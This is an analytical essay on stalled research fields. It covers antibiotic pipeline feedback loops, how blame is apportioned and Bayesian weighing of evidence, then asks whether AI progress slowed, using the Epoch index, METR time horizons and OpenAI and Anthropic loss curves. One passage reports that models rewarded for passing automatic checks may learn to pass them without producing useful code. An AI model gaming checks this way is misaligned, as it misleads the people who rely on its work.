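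In the second loop, when teams leave, the researchers who remain have fewer experienced colleagues, repeat more old mistakes and succeed less often, so more sponsors leave. *Multi-year analysis of the global preclinical antibacterial pipeline* (2024) cites an estimate that only about 3,000 researchers work on antimicrobial resistance, roughly a tenth of the number in cancer research.

The second loop can worsen a decline or empty the field, depending on how strongly sponsors respond to yield and yield responds to their effort. Suppose yield falls by 10 percent, sponsors cut effort by 8 percent in response, and the lost experience lowers yield by another 4 percent. Each later round of cuts is smaller than the last, and yield settles about 17 percent below where it began. But if the first cut in effort had lowered yield by 12 percent instead of 4, each round would be larger than the last, and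 the decline would continue until something outside the loop stopped it.

Cuts can also raise yield, because sponsors drop their worst projects first and the remaining teams duplicate less work. The antibiotic record fits a delayed loss of experience. Programmes begun in the 1980s and 1990s had a high approval rate even though their number fell for much of that time, and the rate dropped only for those begun after 2000.

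Anyone who studies a stalled field late will find low yields, little money and few experts, whether the shortage of ideas or the collapse of incentives came first. By then, fixing the original cause may no longer be enough to revive the field.

### Why blame doesn't divide into percentages

Klug and colleagues say the central problem with antibiotics is "not scientific but economic", while the Pew Charitable Trusts emphasise the science. There may be no answer to what percentage of the stall is due to economics and what percentage to science.

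Suppose a field used to produce ten results a year and now produces one, because both its ideas and its rewards have declined. Restoring the rewards alone would raise output only to two, since there is little left to find. A new source of ideas alone would raise output only to three, since few companies would bother to use it. Doing both would return output to ten.

If we restore the reward first, it adds one result and restoring the ideas then adds eight, so the reward accounts for 11 percent of the nine lost results. If we restore the ideas first, they add two results and restoring the reward then adds seven, so the reward accounts for 78 percent. Better data wouldn't settle which percentage to use, because we already know everything about this field.

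Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that have interacting causes. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses figures on lung cancer. The risk was 0.12 percent for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.95 percent for smokers, 0.67 percent for asbestos workers and 4.51 percent for people exposed to both. For someone exposed to both, avoiding smoking would have removed 85 percent of the risk and avoiding asbestos 79 percent, which adds up to 164 percent.

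Luo and colleagues get a total of 100 percent by splitting responsibility equally when both exposures played an active part in causing a cancer. Smoking then gets about 52 percent, asbestos 46 percent, and background risk the rest. A court dividing damages between two parties needs some rule of this kind, but a different rule would give different percentages from the same data. Weitze points out that methods of this kind contradict one another because people haven't agreed on what they are trying to measure, not because of statistical error.

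Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue in *Degrees of Token Causality* that saying how much each cause contributed helps people decide which ones deserve attention. This works well when the causes' effects simply add up. Suppose a rule prevents five results a year in a field and a chip shortage prevents another four. If fixing each problem restores the results it prevented, whichever is fixed first, then the rule is responsible for 56 percent of the loss. In a stall with feedback loops, the effects don't add up this way.

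A funder can instead ask what a specific change would do. The answer doesn't depend on how anyone divides the blame. In the imaginary field, restoring the reward adds one result a year, finding a new source of ideas adds two, and doing both adds nine.

The change has to be specific. For antibiotics, one could ask how many new classes would enter human trials by 2040 if, starting in 2028, the United States paid $300 million a year for ten years for each new-class drug and changed nothing else. Lowe and Burnett could each give a number. The answer depends on the date, because the same offer in 1990 would have reached companies that still had experienced teams.

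### Weighing the evidence on antibiotics

Bayes' rule shows how far a set of findings should change someone's mind. One starts with the odds between two explanations and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the findings would be under the first explanation than under the second. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), a guide to using the rule on single historical cases, recommends comparing concrete explanations that exclude one another. If two causes might have worked together, the combination should be a separate explanation.

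Suppose antibiotic development stalled because there were too few usable ideas, too small a reward, or both. For brevity, the example leaves out other causes and starts with all three explanations equally probable. The numbers in the table are invented. Each row shows how probable the evidence would be under one explanation relative to the others.

| Evidence | Scarce ideas only | Poor reward only | Both |
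|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery slowed about 20 years before effort fell | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GSK's screening found few leads | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pfizer's screening found few leads | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| AstraZeneca's screening went badly | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Companies went bankrupt selling approved antibiotics | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Product of the column | 192 | 3 | 576 |
| Resulting probability | 25% | 0.4% | 75% |

The bankruptcies get a ratio of only 3 because a company selling a drug closely related to an old one might fail even in a healthy market. On these numbers, scarce ideas alone are 64 times as probable as a poor reward alone, and both together are more probable than either alone.

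The calculation wrongly treats the three companies' failures as independent. Someone who believes the reward was the only problem needs another explanation for GSK's failure, such as a collection of chemicals unsuited to killing bacteria. If GSK's chemicals were unsuitable, Pfizer's probably were too, so Pfizer's failure is hardly surprising. Fairfield and Charman therefore insist on judging each piece of evidence in light of the evidence already in the calculation.

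Suppose GSK's failure keeps its ratio of 4, but Pfizer's gets 1.5 and AstraZeneca's 1.2. Scarce ideas alone are then about seven times as probable as a poor reward alone, down from 64 times. The probability of a poor reward alone rises from 0.4 to 3.4 percent, while that of the combination stays at a little over 70 percent. Fairfield and Charman suggest reserving the word "decisive" for a ratio of about 1,000 to one, and both ratios here are far below that.

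They also warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary, and think one of their main uses is to show where people disagree. A critic might argue that the companies all screened the wrong chemicals, so their failures are almost no evidence of whether better ones existed. That critic could give GSK's result a ratio of 1.2 and the other two results no weight. The probability that a poor reward alone caused the stall would then be 17 percent, close to the 21 percent for scarce ideas alone. The critic and the original analyst agree about the bankruptcies and the order of events, so to settle their dispute, someone would have to screen a collection of chemicals that can get into bacteria and see whether it yields more leads.

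## Has AI progress slowed?

Before asking why AI progress has slowed, we have to check whether it has. Antibiotic classes are fairly easy to count once people agree on a definition, but AI capability has no natural unit. Most arguments about the pace of progress rely on two measures. One combines scores from many tests, and the other rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

### The two main measures

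A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI. For a similar index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula:

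probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty.
- a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones.
- σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If a question has a difficulty of 0 and an a of 1, a model's chance of answering it correctly rises from 27 to 73 percent as its ability rises from −1 to 1. A later improvement of the same size, from 4 to 6, raises that chance only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent. On a benchmark full of such questions, progress seems to stop even though models are improving as fast as before. Combining benchmarks corrects for this as long as the best models still get some of the questions wrong.

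The size of a point on the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, at 150. A rise from 150 to 170 may be a larger or smaller improvement than the rise from 130 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius, and that without such units nobody can show that AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall".

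This objection is strongest against claims about gradual change. Stretching a scale smoothly can make steady progress look faster or slower over time, just as corn yields seemed to slow when economists switched from measuring growth in bushels to percentages. But it can't make progress look twice as fast from a particular date, so a sharp bend in the trend is better evidence of a real change than a gentle curve is.

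METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly involving software, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them, recording how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

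The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily take over any two hours of an employee's day, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, and the people who set the times knew no more about each project than a new employee would. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

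Both measures can mislead when companies train models on tasks like those in the tests. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes automatic checks may learn to pass them without writing code that anyone wants. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study of fixes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark therefore exaggerates how useful the agents are, but it exaggerates how fast they are improving only if the rejected share has been growing.

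### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Many users and commentators found it disappointing, and some concluded that AI progress was levelling off.

METR's results seemed to support them. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) compared GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record holder, and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3. The horizon for 80 percent success had grown only from 20 minutes to 25. Another user called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which progress keeps accelerating. The scenario's curve reached four hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025.

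From o3 in April to GPT-5 in August, METR's 50 percent time horizon grew by about half. That amounts to doubling every six and a half months, close to the seven-month trend METR estimated at the time. The result was evidence against rapid acceleration, but not of a slowdown.

The ECI gives the disappointed users slightly more support. Epoch AI scored o3 about 17 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out ten months earlier, a rate of about 20 points a year. GPT-5 then added 3.2 points in just under four months, or about 10 points a year. However, o3's score has a margin of error of two to three points in either direction, which is enough to create an apparent slowdown or hide a real one over such a short period. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had added another four points.

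Time horizons soon grew faster than METR's old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the figures METR revised in 2026, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The essay predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers or actions) made up a sizable share of spending on computing. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was small, but not indefinitely.

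METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen hours is seven times GPT-5's horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests with longer and more open-ended tasks that METR published in November. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress had not reached the plateau that some people saw in GPT-5.

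### The speed-up of 2024

Progress had sped up before GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October. Companies were starting to develop *reasoning models* at the time, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning.

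In its 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results and checked how well each predicted the later ones. That check matters because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly. It also repeated the analysis in a way that stopped more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

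Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. For these, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted the results best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. Companies began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they began giving models more computing power to answer each question, so it is also hard to say which change was responsible.

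On WeirdML, models improved steadily but did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted the results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained them much for such conditions. If that explains the result, the speed-up on the other measures partly reflects what companies chose to train for. Those measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A change of pace would also be hard to detect on WeirdML because the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

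### Anthropic since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for a more recent speed-up at one company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, studied its internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

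The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

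METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks that factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind this guess. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,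 so publishing it might not settle the matter.

Part of the rise may have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a jump with Mythos and no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that pattern. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits it quite well. A forecaster who accepts this fit should expect future progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate rather than 1.9, because the jump may not happen again.

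nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, doubts that AI assistance caused the acceleration at all. The pace of the industry's best models roughly doubled in 2024, but this was mainly because OpenAI's models sped up and took the lead. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company therefore had one speed-up of about the same size. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both, and that it simply reached Anthropic later.

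This would help explain why METR's estimate is lower when it includes all developers, since a company that is catching up accelerates more than the industry as a whole. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the company's trend changed. Epoch AI scored it 7.5 points above Anthropic's best model from four months earlier. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have started training models to reason long before it did so on a large scale. That is plausible, but outsiders don't have the training records to confirm it.

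Both causes may have contributed to Anthropic's speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has greatly increased the amount of research Anthropic can do, but also thinks that reinforcement learning made progress easier. Future scores could help separate the two. If reinforcement learning arrived late and AI assistance matters little, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line or rise more slowly. If better models increasingly speed up the research that produces their successors, the line may bend upwards again. Neither explanation implies that Anthropic's progress has slowed.

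### Benchmarks and real research

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models are far worse at real research than benchmarks imply. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. Naam's central estimate for real tasks inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Part of this gap arises because OpenAI's researchers were not necessarily using the industry's best model. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the gap is 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

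Real work is probably much harder for AI than benchmarks are. METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when their work is scored on overall quality instead of by automatic checks. Their performance also varies by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

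But low performance doesn't imply slow improvement. Suppose the horizon on benchmarks is 133 times as long as the horizon on real tasks, and both double every four months. The ratio between them then stays the same. Since 133 is about seven doublings, the real-task horizon would reach any given length about 28 months after the benchmark horizon did.

OpenAI's own figures suggest rapid improvement. Its agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, from 80 percent at 25 minutes to 50 percent at 2 hours 17 minutes, that gain implies a time horizon about 3.6 times as long. Over seven months, that is a doubling about every four months, close to METR's trend. The estimate is rough because success on OpenAI's tasks may fall with length more steeply or more gently than it did for GPT-5.

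The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says its researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work. The success rate understates the improvement if the two-to-four-hour tasks became harder between March and October, but overstates it if researchers learned to give agents only the tasks they are good at. OpenAI also cautions that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as measures such as the amount of code its researchers write.

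Naam also claims that between June and October 2026, the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. This is better evidence of slow progress than the size of the gap, but it covers only four months. As critics have told Naam, the 80 percent threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible because the agent lacks permission to use a file or the instructions make no sense, a model must complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed at 80 percent overall. Measured horizons could then stay short for a long time even while models improved a great deal on feasible tasks.

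An experiment that keeps the task fixed avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single, well-specified task, but it suggests that the newer model was better for practical research as well as on benchmarks.

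Models still do poorly at work that depends on judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. In the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To find out whether models are improving slowly at such work, researchers would have to give the same tasks to several generations of them.

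### Which claims of slowing survive

On tasks that a computer can check, the best AI models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before, and Anthropic's have probably been improving even faster since October 2025. Progress can be slower than *AI 2027* predicted, or leave AI worse than a good employee, without having slowed down.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) weakly supports the claim that progress slowed in mid-2025, but only for the months between o3 and GPT-5. METR's time horizon does not support it. If there was a pause, it was over by November. WeirdML supports the narrower claim that the acceleration was not universal.

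For real research, the evidence supports only the claim that between June and October 2026, the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew more slowly than forecasters expected. This doesn't show a slowdown, because Naam compares that growth with forecasts, not with an earlier period at OpenAI. On tasks that depend on judgement, there is too little history to say whether progress has sped up or slowed.

These measures test fully trained models. They could keep rising even if companies were getting smaller improvements in pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text during the first stage of training.

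## The pretraining slowdown of 2023 to 2025

From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI made little progress in pretraining, although its models kept getting better at the tasks people gave them. In early 2026, pretraining began to improve again, and quickly. Because the stall has ended, we can compare what people believed during it with what happened next.

### The wall of 2024

AI companies had long relied on *scaling laws*, regular patterns in how a model's loss falls as its size, training data and compute increase. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic the same month. Many commentators concluded that scaling had hit a wall, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied.

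Capability scores gave the pessimists some support. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, when the reports of a wall appeared.

Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it earlier that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a December talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, he blamed the limited supply of text, which isn't growing along with computing power because there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel, said the field had reached "peak data" and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end.

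Sutskever was describing an input shortage. If he was right, loss should have levelled off at every company that had used up the available text and stayed there until somebody found a substitute. He mentioned text written by AI models as one possible substitute.

### How to calculate the loss

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a loss. For each token in a test text, one looks up the probability that the model gave it, takes the negative natural logarithm and then averages the results:

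loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a line of code ends with two tokens, and a model gives the first a probability of 50 percent and the second 25 percent. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.04. A better model gives the first token the same 50 percent but gives the second 40 percent, which lowers the loss to 0.80.

*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model's perplexity is about 2.8, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The second model's is about 2.2.

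Loss is a useful measure of pretraining, but it doesn't fully capture a model's ability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model's loss on ordinary text would be very high.

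### OpenAI's curve

Outsiders had little way to check claims that pretraining had hit a wall until November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its own models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from pretraining and that other methods mostly harness it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures partly to support a proposal for shared limits on loss.

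OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same held-out text from its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it fell below 0.8 in 2026. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 37, 40 and 45 percent for the correct next token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

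METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Progress from 2022 to early 2026 was also uneven, which a single trend line hides. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, as in Epoch AI's data, the loss fell by 0.08 in the year before GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the 14 months before GPT-4o. The pace of 2026 is therefore about twice that of the year before GPT-4, but many times that of the stall in between.

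Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 in pretraining, although it came almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The main exception during the stall was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion internally and released in February 2025. Its loss of about 0.876 was clearly lower than that of its predecessors, even though it was the model behind the first reports that pretraining had hit a wall.

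### Better models with the same loss

Anthropic replied to OpenAI in December 2026 by publishing its own loss curve. It also compared losses with scores on its version of the ECI. The table uses the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | similar for all three Claude models | 130 |
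| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | similar for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | similar for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Across the three Claude models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, scores rose by ten points while losses hardly differed. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points and the loss fell by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

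A flat loss is easier to explain if OpenAI built several products from one pretrained model. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the AI Futures Project compared the products' prices and knowledge cutoffs to try to work out which ones shared a base. It guessed that o1 was GPT-4o with further training, and that the o3 released in April 2025 used the similarly cheap GPT-4.1. The losses OpenAI later published fit this guess well, since o1's loss matches GPT-4o's and o3's is very slightly lower.

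If the guess is right, part of the flat stretch comes from OpenAI reusing a base model instead of pretraining a new one. Models built on the same base share its pretraining loss, so they don't show how well a new attempt would have gone. The number of new base models therefore matters more than the number of points on the graph, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

GPT-4.5 helps explain why a company might have accepted a flat loss. AI Futures Project estimates that it was about five times as large as GPT-4o, and OpenAI charged roughly 15 times as much for its output. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3. In early 2025, a manager choosing between a larger base model and more reinforcement learning had a good commercial reason to choose reinforcement learning.

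This pattern extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examines reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best of these downloadable models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). Roughly half of the progress in these models therefore came from something perplexity doesn't measure. Ivanov got similar results with code and web text, but is unsure whether they apply to closed models.

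### Why the loss stalled and then fell

Raschka thinks pretraining never plateaued and people simply found it boring. Most attention had gone to reinforcement learning and to the software that lets models act as agents. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining. On this account, researchers shifted their effort to a related problem where the rewards were greater.

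But OpenAI may have tried to improve pretraining and failed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum reply to METR's analysis, calls it common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A large training run can fail because the loss stops falling, thousands of chips don't work together reliably, or the resulting model costs too much to run. In the first two cases, engineers may need months to find the fault, and outsiders see no new model.

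gw connects the recovery with a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. If ten improvements each lower the loss by 0.01, and the company can use them only when it next trains a large base model, the loss stays flat for two years and then drops by 0.1 at once. The researchers may have worked at a steady pace throughout.

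Larger computers could have made the fall steeper. OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing while it struggled with pretraining, so it had what gw calls a compute overhang, more computing capacity than its pretraining methods could use. Once the company fixed those methods, it could train several larger models in quick succession. The dates allow this, since gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra and notes that outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

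gw concludes that ordinary human research, together with the unused computers, is "the null hypothesis to beat", and that METR made a mistake by leaving it out of the report. gw doesn't claim to know that it is true. The account fits the dates and needs no new force to explain them, which is a real advantage. However, it relies on an executive's description of his own product and on widely repeated reports of failure, neither of which gives the size of any single improvement.

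AI may also have begun to speed up research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI caused most of the recent acceleration, according to a guess by METR. Davidson adds that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so larger training runs alone are unlikely to explain the acceleration there.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computers for experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. Davidson and Tadepalli can both be right, because experiments and final training runs use compute separately.

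AI is unlikely to have caused the first drop at OpenAI. If Spud took three or four months to train, the company must have settled most of its methods by the end of 2025. Its agents completed only 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026, and presumably fewer before that. AI could have contributed much more to the models of late 2026. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

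### Could the graph be misleading?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies long-run trends in AI, worries that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out text is small, so an odd sample of code could favour some models.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens. Each token then covers more text and is harder to predict, so a model whose loss would have been 0.86 has a loss of about 0.905 instead, which would almost completely hide an improvement from 0.91 to 0.86.

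The tokenizer could therefore have made the stall look worse than it was. But OpenAI made that change in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026 unless the company changed something else then. The choice of test text is a more serious problem for the later years. Newer models' training data probably covers more recent programming tools and includes more code written by AI. If the held-out code resembles that material, the models' loss on it will fall faster than their loss on ordinary prose.

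Anthropic's curve is the best check available, since the company used different data. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the shapes of the two curves can be compared but their heights can't, because each company measures loss in its own units. Techkoll reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept falling. It would be an odd coincidence if measurement errors had produced an acceleration at both companies in the same year, but it is quite possible that the bend in OpenAI's curve is exaggerated.

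METR's researchers would expect a sudden improvement in pretraining to show up in capability scores, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index bends at the corresponding time, which is another reason for caution. In a note of 5 December 2026, three of them proposed that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example by working through a problem in writing. Progress in that skill can raise scores even if the loss barely changes.

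Suppose capability rises by 20 points a year. In 2024 and 2025, better pretraining contributes two of those points each year, and better use of written reasoning contributes 18. In 2026, pretraining contributes 14 and reasoning six. Pretraining's contribution has grown sevenfold, but total progress hasn't changed. METR presents this kind of shift only as a possible explanation, in a note that had less review than its full reports. But the explanation fits the earlier years, when capability rose faster as reasoning models arrived while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed.

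### Applying the seven tests

Loss improved more slowly while AI companies were spending more than ever. That pattern normally suggests depletion or an input shortage, but total spending doesn't show how much effort went into pretraining. Effort on pretraining may have fallen before progress slowed if OpenAI moved its best researchers and most of its new chips to reinforcement learning, but not if gw is right about two years of failed attempts. Without internal budgets, we can't tell which came first, so the order of events can't show why progress slowed.

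Yield is just as hard to judge. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, OpenAI lowered the loss by 0.028, so scaling still worked, but whether that was a good result depends on how much compute the company used. Where the failure occurred is somewhat more informative. GPT-4.5 succeeded in pretraining but did poorly as a product, which points to weak rewards, whereas failed training runs would point to technical trouble, though the same company could have had both.

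Universities can't afford such training runs, so the nearest substitute for researchers outside the market in this test is another company. Anthropic continued to make progress, which suggests that OpenAI's stall had causes of its own, because a common shortage of text or ideas should have affected both companies. This is only moderate evidence, since Anthropic may have been catching up, and progress across its three Sonnet models was also flat for a stretch.

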